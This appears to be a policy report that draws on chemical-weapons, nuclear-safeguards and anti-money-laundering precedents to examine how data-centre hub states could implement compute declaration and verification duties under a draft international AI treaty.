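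The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) is for officials who don't know where to start. It takes them through their country's circumstances, the agencies and companies involved, and the gaps in existing law. They finish with an action plan for two or three years. Each task in the plan has a responsible agency, a budget and a date, which makes a bill harder to forget.

A member can send its draft law to the OPCW in The Hague for review. In the year to July 2025, OPCW lawyers went through texts from six members provision by provision and answered questions from two others. VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on treaty verification, drafts such laws for free, according to its *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*. VERTIC can also write a single law that covers several weapons treaties, so a small parliament doesn't have to debate a separate law for each.

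The OPCW then held legislative review forums with two of the members it had advised, Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe. Their delegates met with OPCW lawyers, discussed the comments on their drafts and agreed on next steps. In April 2025, the OPCW also brought together delegates from 23 African states that lacked a complete law. They used role plays to practice answering people at home who think the law is unnecessary.

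The Influential Visitors Programme exists only to persuade. It invites senior officials and legislators to The Hague when a bill is close to adoption. In July 2025, the Marshall Islands, which had belonged to the treaty for 21 years without reporting a law, sent a delegation that included three members of parliament. The delegation presented a plan for passing its bill and promised to follow it.

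Mentoring comes last and deals with the daily work of a national authority. Officials from an experienced authority and a less experienced one visit each other to discuss inspections, trade controls or the authority's own organization. The OPCW reports exchanges in the year to July 2025 between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. It doesn't say which country was the mentor, but it seems to list the mentor first, since Kenya has no reported law and Guatemala has only part of one. Malaysia would then be Sri Lanka's mentor. Sri Lanka's law was already complete, so the two probably talked mostly about running the system.

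Governments also arrange such partnerships themselves. Britain is working with Ghana's national authority and earlier mentored Zambia's, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Zambia's law is now complete and Ghana's is partial, although Britain's help may not explain the difference.

The OPCW gives this help on a fairly small scale. At six drafts a year, it would need more than ten years to review one from each of the 63 members whose laws are still incomplete.

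### What the results show

Between 2013 and July 2025, the number of members whose law covers all seven initial measures rose from 107 to 130, or from just over half of the membership to two-thirds. At that pace, about two a year, the remaining 63 would take more than 30 years to do the same. Of those, 36 have laws that cover only some of the measures, and 27 have reported no law at all, down from 47 in 2013.

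Of the 27 members with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, so a missing draft is rarely the obstacle. Some of these drafts have been stalled for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and are starting again.

The OPCW attributes delays in passing these laws more to politics and administration than to a lack of legal skill. Governments have more pressing problems, an election removes the ministers who understood the bill, ministries can't agree on it, or the official in charge leaves and nobody takes over the file. Only a few countries report that they lack the expertise to write the law. Spence found several of the same causes in 2004, before members received two decades of model texts and workshops. A good template for a compute law might therefore save a government a few months of drafting but leave most of a years-long delay in place.

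Members have to ask for help, so it also tends not to reach those that need it most. In March 2025 the OPCW sent every member a questionnaire about its laws. Only 9 of the 27 members with no reported law answered (33 percent), compared with 127 of the other 166 (77 percent).

The answers are only partly reliable, because members report on their own laws. In 2025, some members described less complete laws than they had in earlier years. The OPCW contacted them and some corrected their answers, which suggests poor record-keeping more than repeal. When a member doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. Kiribati and Niue still count as complete based on information from 2010. The OPCW's lawyers can partly check the answers, because 159 members have sent in the text of some or all of their measures.

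Better paperwork may also explain part of the rise. Two members, the Philippines and Samoa, moved to the complete list in the latest year. The OPCW upgraded both after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their laws. It partly credits better contact with Pacific governments for Samoa's update. Either country may have had the necessary law for some time before the upgrade.

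It is harder still to tell how much of the rise is due to assistance, because there was no comparison group of similar states that received no help. Members that ask for a legal review have usually already decided to legislate, and the visits to The Hague are for countries whose bills are nearly finished. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also separately required members to pass similar laws. The assistance probably sped up some laws and improved others, but the totals would look much the same if it had made only a small difference.

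The OPCW's totals cover the laws members have enacted, but not how well they enforce them. They leave out prosecutions and how often officials check a factory's figures. The OPCW's framework lists submitting declarations as an obligation, but comparing them with other sources as a best practice. A national authority could therefore forward whatever companies sent it without checking and still appear fully compliant.

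Laws also go out of date. In November 2019, members agreed to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change became binding in June 2020. Five years later, it was in effect in 82 of the 193 members. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW, including the 27 with no law to amend. In some of the 82, the change applied automatically under national law. Article 28 of the sample law instead lets ministers update the list by regulation.

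Compute rules would need updating much more often than a list of nerve agents. If a treaty lowered its threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, a state that had written "16" into an act of parliament would have to amend the act. Its operators could lawfully ignore the new limit until it did.

### The hub states' record

The OPCW lists the hub states of Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as having laws that cover all the initial measures. Two other Gulf monarchies, Bahrain and Kuwait, have partial laws and are considering drafts. Kuwait's laws are still incomplete although it joined in 1997, and because it is rich, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

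The hubs' chemical weapons laws are probably the most encouraging evidence that they could write a compute declaration law. These laws involve a similar kind of duty, and most predate the present interest in AI. Ireland passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1997, the year the treaty took effect, but Singapore passed its act in 2000, three years after joining, and Malaysia in 2005, five years after joining. Delays that long would not fit within the draft compute treaty's 120 days.

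How promptly these states file their declarations roughly shows what happens after the law passes. Members must declare the previous year's activities by March 31. The table draws on the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

| Host | Initial measures | Declaration for 2024, due March 31, 2025 | On time with the declaration for 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
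| Ireland | Complete | April 2, 2025 | No, but warned of difficulties |
| Singapore | Complete | April 4, 2025 | No, but warned of difficulties |
| Malaysia | Complete | March 24, 2025 | Yes |
| UAE | Complete | March 26, 2025 | Not on the list |
| Saudi Arabia | Complete | February 20, 2025 | Yes |
| Qatar | Complete | March 17, 2025 | Yes |
| Bahrain | Partial | June 3, 2025 | Not on the list |
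| Kuwait | Partial | March 30, 2026 | Yes |

Ireland and Singapore, two of the most capable administrations in the table, both filed their declarations for 2024 late, Ireland by two days and Singapore by four. Nineteen other members with something to declare were also late, including Belgium and Denmark. Singapore has more to report than most hubs, including a site that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, and it filed its forecast for that site on time. Delays of a few days are little evidence of whether the figures are right.

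The UAE may have had a better excuse in 2026, since the Iranian attacks came in the month the declaration was due. But Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait all filed on time that year. Kuwait's declaration for 2024, however, was almost a year late. Kuwait submitted it on March 30, 2026, one day before the next one was due.

A state can submit its declaration on time without a complete law. Kenya has no reported law, yet it met the deadline in both years. Its companies may report voluntarily or under some other rule.

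The timetable would be much tighter for compute. The chemical treaty gives members 90 days after the end of each year to declare that year's activities, and Ireland and Singapore have had since 1997 to get used to that. Under the draft compute treaty, they would have to update the whole register every quarter.

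## Assistance under Resolution 1540, nuclear safeguards and financial-crime rules

Kuwait's case suggests that money and free legal advice do not always produce a complete law. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council made a similar duty binding on every state and set up a committee to find help for states carrying it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency excused states with very little nuclear material from most safeguards procedures, and some states share inspectors. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists states that fall short, and it listed the UAE in 2022.

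### A duty for every UN member

In 2003, American and European agencies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts had passed through Dubai from a Malaysian factory, which made them for the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Neither Malaysia nor the UAE had an export control law suited to the case.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 the following April. It requires all states to ban private groups and individuals from making, acquiring or moving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, states also have to account for related materials, protect them, and control their export, transit and financing. These duties apply even to states that never joined the weapons treaties.

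The vote was unanimous, but the resolution "was not easily adopted," according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Many governments disliked the idea of 15 states legislating for everyone else.

Those 15 Council members also make up the committee that oversees the resolution. The committee mainly collects information. It cannot punish states and does not investigate violations. By November 2025 it had first reports from 185 of the 193 UN members, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). But a state can send its first report before it has passed any of the required laws, and some reports are old. Liberia's most recent one dates from 2013.

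The committee's experts use the reports to fill in a matrix for each state, a table with one field for each measure. An "X" means they found evidence of a relevant measure, and a question mark means the law a state cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means they don't have enough information, so counting blanks as missing laws would probably underestimate how well states carry out the resolution. Counting the X's would overestimate it because, according to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, even an "X" does not mean that the state has fully met the obligation.

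A state can also write a voluntary action plan that sets out its priorities. Since 2007, 39 states, or one in five, have submitted 48 plans. Writing one can take a lot of work. Costa Rica held its first workshop on a plan in August 2025. At a second workshop eight months later, which Germany paid for, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions discussed what to include, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (2026). Costa Rica was still writing the plan by then, and any new laws would come later.

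### Matching requests with offers

A state that wants help uses a template to describe the help it needs and identify the relevant paragraph of the resolution. It sends the form to the committee's chair through its mission in New York. The committee publishes the request and passes it to governments and organizations that have offered assistance. One of them may then agree to help.

The 1540 Committee calls itself a "clearing house." Its own experts help states write reports, action plans and requests for assistance, as far as resources allow. According to a guide from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, the committee matches states with other providers for drafting laws, training customs officers and supplying detection equipment. By contrast, the OPCW's own lawyers review draft laws for members of the chemical weapons treaty.

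The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually provides the help with nuclear law, publishing sample provisions and reviewing drafts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemical weapons, and VERTIC drafts laws on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of these programs would exist without Resolution 1540, and some were running before it was adopted in 2004.

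The committee has moved a little closer to giving legal advice. In September 2025, 21 years after the resolution, it approved its first technical guide, which covers export control laws, licensing and lists of controlled goods. It also has a pilot project to collect useful examples of national laws, but neither the guide nor the project provides a model law that a parliament could adopt.

On paper, potential helpers outnumber the states asking for help by nearly three to one. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reports that 46 states and 20 organizations have offered assistance, while the committee counted 33 requests for matchmaking from 24 states in its June 2025 review. But many of the offers may be out of date. In 2024 the committee invited all UN members and 39 organizations to update their offers, and by August 2025 only two states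 and one organization had done so.

The committee has received few new requests by any of the reported counts. In November 2025, the chair told the Security Council that the committee had received five that year. Three weeks earlier, 1540 Committee (2025) had given the same figure for the period since October 2024, and in August the chair had reported no new requests for matchmaking so far in 2025. The counts may differ because the five include requests for the committee's own help, or because some date from late 2024.

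It is unknown how many requests led to actual help. The chair's 2025 briefings give totals for requests and offers but not for requests met. The 1540 Committee depends partly on states to report back, and it noted that only two did so in a reporting period that included October 2024. In 2021, *Assistance Support Initiative*, from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, found that formal requests were going unmatched despite hundreds of assistance activities on offer around the world.

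A low success rate would not prove that states go without help, because they can approach the IAEA or a friendly government directly. Two hubs, Singapore and the Philippines, reviewed each other's export controls and published the outcome in January 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New?*. A government that knows what it needs may get more useful help from a neighbor with a working system than from a request to the Committee.

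### A committee short of people and agreement

The committee is supposed to have nine experts. In March 2026 it had six, and the three vacancies were still under discussion, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). That is about one expert for every 32 of the 193 states, and the experts have to update the matrices before a full review of the resolution, due by December 2027.

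The Arms Control Association had already pointed out in an early analysis that the Security Council added tasks every time it extended the 1540 Committee's mandate, without increasing the committee's resources to match.

Disagreement on the Council makes the shortage worse. The 1540 Committee held no formal meeting between December 2, 2024, and June 17, 2025, according to its own log, and it had no chair until the end of May. Its members could not agree on a program of work in 2025, even after six revisions of the draft. They agreed on one for 2026, partly because Britain, which wrote it, left out anything that might cause a dispute. The committee was again without a chair in March 2026.

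The experts need the committee's approval for their proposed activities, and any member can object. Russia wants to keep them under strict direction, while the United States wants to give them more freedom. American diplomats complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. An unrelated dispute between members could therefore delay a visit that a small state had requested. The same could happen under any compute treaty that gave rival powers a veto over routine assistance.

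It is hard to tell what all this has achieved. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group that includes Singapore and Malaysia, now have export control laws. That is progress since 2004, when Singapore was the clear leader in the region, but five members still have none 22 years after they became legally bound to adopt them.

### Lighter duties for states with little nuclear material

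The IAEA has tried to reduce what it asks of states that have hardly any nuclear material to declare. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state has to keep accounts of its material, report changes and admit inspectors. These requirements make sense for Japan, which has dozens of reactors, but seem excessive for a state whose only uranium is a few samples in a university.

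In the early 1970s the IAEA began to offer such states a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed duties in their safeguards agreements. A state qualifies if it has no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility and stays within three limits: one kilogram of plutonium or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, ten metric tons of natural uranium, and twenty metric tons of thorium. About a hundred states have had a protocol.

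The original protocol excused a state from inspections because it had little nuclear material, but without inspections or a first report, the IAEA had only the state's word that this was true. The limits were also significant, since by the IAEA's own measure a state might be able to make one bomb from roughly ten tons of natural uranium after enriching it.

The problem became urgent when Saudi Arabia asked for a protocol in 2005. The IAEA's board approved the request in June, although several Western governments had urged the Saudis to accept more checks. In September the board changed the protocol's standard text.

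| Duty | Original protocol | Protocol since September 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States with little material and none in a facility | The same, but only if they have no facility and no plans for one |
| First report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build |
| IAEA inspections | Suspended | Allowed |

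Each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state, so the board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. The IAEA had to persuade each of those states separately. Nearly twenty years later, more than a dozen still had the old text. Singapore accepted the new text in 2008, but Saudi Arabia kept the old one until the end of 2024, by which time it had almost finished a research reactor.

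The revised version seems a good deal for both sides. A small state files one report and then does little unless something changes, and inspectors may still visit if they have doubts. The serious mistake was to give so many states an exemption that nobody could check and that had no end date.

Exemptions work only for states that have little to declare. Malaysia has a research reactor and the UAE has four large power reactors, so both need proper national authorities. In 2020 the IAEA started COMPASS, a program that gives such authorities software, equipment, training and legal advice chosen to fill their gaps. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the seven states in the pilot. This kind of help is closer to what a data center hub would need than a template law is, because it covers the daily work after the law has passed.

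### Shared inspectors

Ireland, which has no nuclear power, does not need its own nuclear inspectorate because it belongs to Euratom, under which the European Commission checks civil nuclear material in all EU member states. Companies and laboratories send records of their nuclear material directly to the Commission, whose inspectors compare them with what is on site. The IAEA also runs its own checks and shares equipment and some of the work with Euratom.

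A national government can't easily protect a favored company from Euratom. Inspectors have a right to access places, records and people, and if a company refuses, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's highest court. The Commission can also punish a company directly, for example by putting it under outside management for up to four months. It did this in 1990 to a German fuel manufacturer that had shipped uranium to the United States in containers its staff believed were empty.

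Argentina and Brazil found a cheaper method. Both had secretive nuclear programs in the 1980s, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro. It has a small permanent staff and borrows about a hundred inspectors, half from each country, who otherwise work at their countries' nuclear institutions. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

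Borrowing inspectors for a few weeks a year would help a hub that has only four or five suitable engineers. It would also keep officials from inspecting companies their own government wants to please. But ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, worked partly because the two countries had similar programs and similar numbers of experts, and each wanted to look inside the other's plants. Two governments that wanted to protect their tenants might agree to inspect each other leniently. Euratom avoids this risk, but only within the EU.

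### Peer review and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing in 40 recommendations. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. None of this is based on a treaty, so governments have no legal duty to the FATF to follow the standards.

In a FATF peer review, called a mutual evaluation, a handful of officials from other countries examine a state's laws and then spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police, banks and lawyers. They rate the state's rules against each FATF recommendation. Since 2013 they have also rated how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The OPCW's count of completed laws doesn't measure how well those laws work in practice.

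If the results are bad enough, the state normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough in that time, the FATF may put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring," usually called the grey list, and agree with it on an action plan with deadlines. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar have been on a harsher blacklist. The FATF reviews progress three times a year. Before removing a state from the list, it sends a team to check that the reforms are real and likely to last.

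The grey list carries no formal sanctions. The FATF only tells its members to take a listing into account, but banks respond by asking more questions, delaying payments and dropping customers who no longer seem worth the trouble. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

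### The UAE, from evaluation to removal

The UAE is also a financial hub, partly because of its low taxes and free zones. The FATF's 2020 report found that the UAE prosecuted few money launderers, especially in Dubai, for a country with such high risks. The country had 39 company registries, including those in the free zones, which made it hard to find out who owned a company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
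| July 2019 | Evaluators visit the UAE |
| April 2020 | The FATF publishes its critical report |
| February 2021 | The UAE creates a central office to coordinate reforms |
| March 2022 | The FATF puts the UAE on the grey list |
| October 2023 | The FATF finds the action plan substantially complete and plans a visit |
| February 2024 | The FATF removes the UAE from the list |

The plan called for more investigations and prosecutions, more staff for the unit that analyzes suspicious payments, more requests to other countries for evidence, and better supervision of businesses such as real estate agents and gold dealers. The UAE finished in just under two years, which was fast for a federation with seven emirates and dozens of free zones.

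The listing did not visibly reduce foreign investment. Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. For an economy of the UAE's size, the average effect estimated by Kida and Paetzold would have been a loss of nearly $40 billion a year in capital inflows. Direct investment is only one kind of capital inflow, though, and it might have grown even faster without the listing. Money leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine also helped Dubai at the time. Still, the government seems to have acted more out of concern for its reputation, or fear of future costs, than in response to losses it had already suffered.

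### Did pressure work faster than assistance?

The threat of being listed, and then the listing, probably did more to change the UAE's system than advice had. When the IMF evaluated the country under the FATF's earlier standards in 2007, it also found serious gaps. The UAE then had more than a decade of follow-up reports and access to expert advice, but the 2019 evaluators still found few prosecutions. The biggest changes came after 2020, when listing had become a real threat. Some of them, including the new central office, came before the UAE was listed, so the year of warning mattered as well as the listing.

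Export controls followed a similar course. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a special category for countries that let sensitive goods slip through, and most observers thought it had the UAE in mind. The UAE issued its first export control law that August but set up the committee to run the system only about two years later. Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, shortly before its prime minister went to a nuclear summit in Washington, which helps explain the timing. American and Japanese officials had been training their Malaysian counterparts for years by then. That training may explain why Malaysia could write a modern law with a catch-all clause, which it now uses for AI chips.

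These cases aren't a fair test. The UAE was rich, well organized and able to hire as many investigators and consultants as it needed. Malta, another small financial hub, left the grey list after a year, in June 2022. Syria and Yemen joined the list in 2010 and were still on it 15 years later, because governments fighting civil wars can't reform their banking supervision even under pressure. Pressure seems to work quickly on states that could have acted earlier but had not made it a priority. Kuwait, with its unfinished chemical weapons law, looks like that kind of state, and most data center hubs are too.

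How quickly a state complies also depends on what it could lose. Almost every country needs foreign banks, so the FATF can hurt a state without any government imposing a sanction. The 1540 committee has no similar power. A state loses nothing by ignoring the committee's letters, and eight states have yet to send a first report.

### Objections to the grey list

Many governments think the system is unfair. About 40 members set rules for about 200 jurisdictions, and the UAE and Qatar are represented in the FATF only through the Gulf Cooperation Council. Most countries on the grey list have been poor or middle-income. The United States has never been on it, although in 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership. Its other ratings were much better, so it did not meet the criteria for listing, but a finance minister in a listed country might reasonably object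 that anonymous American companies also hide money.

The harm can also fall on people who had nothing to do with the problem. When banks decide that a whole country is risky, migrants pay more to send money home and charities lose their accounts. The FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time before any listing.

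Another complaint is that states learn to satisfy evaluators without stopping much crime. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most still had serious trouble making them work. The FATF rates results as well as laws to address this, but officials can also work toward a statistic. For example, the UAE's plan called for more reports of suspicious transactions, but a bank can double its reports by sending in cases it would once have dismissed. An increase in prosecutions is better evidence, though prosecutors under time pressure may choose easy cases.

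European politicians doubted that the UAE had changed as much as the FATF thought. In April 2024, two months after the removal, the European Parliament blocked a proposal to take the UAE off the EU's separate list of high-risk countries, and the EU did not remove it until the summer of 2025. The delay may have been partly due to anger over trade with Russia, but it also reflected how long it takes to find out whether a government will keep enforcing its rules after evaluators leave. Two years of rising enforcement figures show only that it can enforce them while evaluators are watching.

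## What assistance for compute declarations could look like

Pressure can get a government to act, but its officials still need to know what to put in a law and how to read a chip inventory. A hub could lack any of the five parts of implementation capacity. The table lists the help that seems most likely to supply each one.

| Missing part | Remedy | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
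| Legal power | A checklist of what the law must contain | It costs little and exposes gaps | Under the chemical weapons treaty, most states without a law already had a draft |
| Information | Delivery records from chip makers and exporters | They include chips that nobody declared | They go out of date when owners resell |
| Staff | Fewer routine duties and better software | Officials have more time for inspections | Small clusters may escape attention |
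| Expertise | Engineers on loan or shared with neighbors | A hub needs only four or five | They leave, and may have divided loyalties |
| Independence | Inspectors from abroad | They don't answer to the host's investment agency | The host has to let them in |

Hubs need different kinds of help. Singapore can afford engineers, so a grant to hire them would change little, but faster access to foreign records might have helped its police trace the missing servers. Even with an excellent law, a Gulf authority might be unable to contradict a state-owned company, so it would need outside inspectors more than lawyers.

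### A compute checklist

Nobody seems to have published a legal checklist for compute declarations, so the outline below is an inference from the chemical weapons checklist and from the gaps in the hubs' current laws.

| Element | What the law should contain | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | AI chip, cluster, operator and H100-equivalent, with the threshold in a regulation | Laws based on megawatts or revenue miss small clusters |
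| Duty to declare | Operators declare their chips and name the owner; landlords list tenants that draw over 20 kilowatts | In a rented hall, nobody may know who has to report |
| Power to inspect | Entry to declared sites at short notice and to suspected sites with a fast warrant; power to open and test servers; access for foreign inspectors | Energy and environmental inspectors cannot count chips |
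| Penalties | Fines in proportion to the value of undeclared chips; criminal liability for deliberate false statements | Flat fines can be tiny compared with the chips' value |
| Confidentiality | Limits on who sees information about individual sites; penalties for leaks; protection for whistleblowers | Companies fear competitors and hostile states |
| National authority | One named body with a budget, access to other agencies' records and no duty to promote investment | Several ministries each have part of the information |

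The duty to declare would have to cover state companies, universities and free zones. Landlords would have to declare only their tenants' electricity use.

Singapore's maximum fine for a company with no local customers is S$1 million. A fine equal to the full value of the undeclared chips would deter more, but it could also frighten an honest company into hiding a mistake, so the law should waive the fine for operators who correct their declarations before an inspection.

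A hub that copied only the chemical weapons treaty's seven initial measures would leave out declarations and inspections, the two parts of a compute law it needs most.

### Why the threshold belongs in a regulation

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year as developers find more efficient methods. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run prohibited under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the same capability needed only a third as much computation a year later, the cluster could reach it in about eight months.

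To keep the time at two years, the treaty would have to lower its threshold to about five H100-equivalents after one year and about two after the second. At five, a single standard server with eight H100s would need a declaration. At the 60-fold rate, the threshold would fall below one H100 within a year. The draft treaty restricts AI research partly to slow this trend, and the threshold could stay higher if the restrictions worked. An updatable threshold would keep the treaty workable for longer, but as Barnett points out, regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

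The draft lets the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Singapore's Parliament took 29 days to pass its data center law, after months of drafting and consultation. If a state wrote the threshold into an act, even a fast parliament would still be debating the change when it lapsed or became permanent.

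The objection is that a foreign official could in effect change a country's criminal law. In Ireland, only the Oireachtas can make laws for the state, and ministers may fill in details only within the policies an act sets. A hub could meet this objection by writing a range into the act, such as 1 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, and letting a minister set the threshold within it. Parliament could keep the right to annul the minister's decision, and companies newly covered by the change would need a few weeks to comply.

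### Four designs and who has proposed them

Most of the forms of assistance that worked elsewhere have not reached AI treaty proposals.

| Design | Precedent | Status for compute declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Template law or checklist | Chemical weapons treaty | Inference from precedent |
| Lighter duties for states with few clusters | Small quantities protocols for nuclear material | Inference, though the draft treaty phases in clusters by size |
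| Shared regional inspectorate | Euratom and ABACC | Inference from precedent |
| Lent technical staff | ABACC's borrowed inspectors and OPCW mentoring | Related proposals exist, but not for staff inside a host's authority |

A template law is the cheapest of the four and could be ready before a treaty is. It would be most useful in Ireland and Malaysia, which have the most to enact. The international agency that Belfield proposes would be well suited to write the template, but the plan doesn't include one.

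Lighter duties for states with almost no AI chips would mainly help hubs indirectly, by leaving the international body more time for hubs. Such a state could file one report a year and accept an inspection if doubts arose, which the original nuclear exemptions did not require. The limit on how many chips a qualifying state could have would need to be low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in 117 days, so a state with that many could host the whole run between two yearly reports.

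An appendix to the draft treaty gives all governments a phased schedule. They are expected to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with about two years for the rest. This is more realistic than the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. A hub should ask negotiators to put the phased schedule in the treaty itself, because it would let a new authority learn on a few large sites first.

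A regional inspectorate would make the most sense for Singapore and Malaysia. By the earlier staffing estimate, they might need seven or eight hardware engineers in total, who could form one team. They compete for data centers, so each would have a reason to notice if the other was lenient with its tenants, much as Argentina and Brazil had reason to watch each other.

But rivalry could also make them reluctant to show each other their tenants' business. Southeast Asia has no equivalent of the EU's courts to settle disputes. A shared team also wouldn't ease the first rush, because both countries would have the same deadline. Ireland could more easily use the European Commission, which already inspects nuclear sites. The Gulf states seem the least likely to share inspectors, since their state-owned AI companies compete and the Iranian attacks have made the location of chips a military matter.

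The AI literature offers several starting points for lending staff. Belfield would build the international agency out of the network of AI safety institutes and have it try out data center audits. Singapore belongs to that network, and Ireland is linked to it through the EU's AI Office. Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes could join verification pilot projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that the institutes publish yearly technical reports to help governments carry out agreements. The draft treaty would let states "optionally enlist external assistance" to find clusters, but it doesn't specify who would provide it.

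Safety institutes mostly employ people who test AI models, so they may have few engineers to lend. National supercomputing centers would be a better source because their staff install and repair AI servers. Private auditors are another possibility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that the United States accredit independent auditors to check exported chips, though no such system exists yet. A hub could hire the same auditors, provided that the hub, rather than the companies under audit, chose and paid them.

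Some assistance proposals would make it harder for hub states to declare their compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 proposal for technical and financial aid to help countries in the Global South build and run AI compute. This aid could spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but it would give the recipients more chips to declare and not necessarily the staff to count them.

### Whether chip makers already know enough

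A skeptic could argue that hosts need little capacity of their own, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips and a few cloud companies buy most of them. Their records are already on file in the United States. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them.

This is a good argument in the case of large American tenants. If Microsoft's head office reports the company's chips in Dublin, an Irish authority can check a sample and spend its time on other operators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, which a small authority could hardly do for them.

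The argument is much weaker for the other 22 percent. Chinese owners probably hold about 1.1 million of those chips, and smaller or unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would be enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which country it is in.

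Resale is the main reason the records fail to show where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald report that a few big distributors supply a large, scattered network of resellers. The chip maker is generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. American export files record total shipments, not which chips are in a given building today. To trace chips through a foreign company, investigators would need its records and perhaps a visit, which in practice requires help from the host government.

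The records can also be false from the start. On October 1, 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. The indictment alleges that the owner sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them (*5G CATS*, 2026). If the allegations are true, a Malaysian official relying on the sales records would have looked for servers that had already left the country. In cases like this, investigators have had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

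### Checking declarations from outside

Sales records, satellite images and power data still make a declaration harder to fake, because each can expose a different kind of error. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can learn the broad outline of another state's investment in compute and power without its cooperation, but cannot reliably learn what its computers are doing.

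| Evidence | How to compare it with the register | Most useful for | What still requires a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Subtract exports and scrapped chips from deliveries | Clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more | Whether the chips are still there |
| Satellite images | Look for large cooling equipment at undeclared sites | 10,000 or more | Whether the building contains AI chips |
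| Power data | Compare metered use with the declared chips' expected use | 10,000 or more | Whether other machines explain a difference |

The sizes are mostly Scher and colleagues' judgments for national authorities, not test results. Scher and colleagues think sales records help somewhat even with clusters of 16, but not enough to rely on. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

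Power data depends most on the host. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an outsider can't get this data without the power company's cooperation. Unlike offices, AI data centers use electricity steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more willingly than other intelligence, so it may be a good place to start cooperating.

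Nvidia is developing software that could help by estimating a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Johor within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within about 1,000 kilometers. Unless someone has tampered with the system, the chip can't be in Shanghai, but it could be in Singapore, so this method would not settle which of the two hubs should declare it. The network of trusted servers would cost only $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, but the method can't locate chips that are in storage or disconnected.

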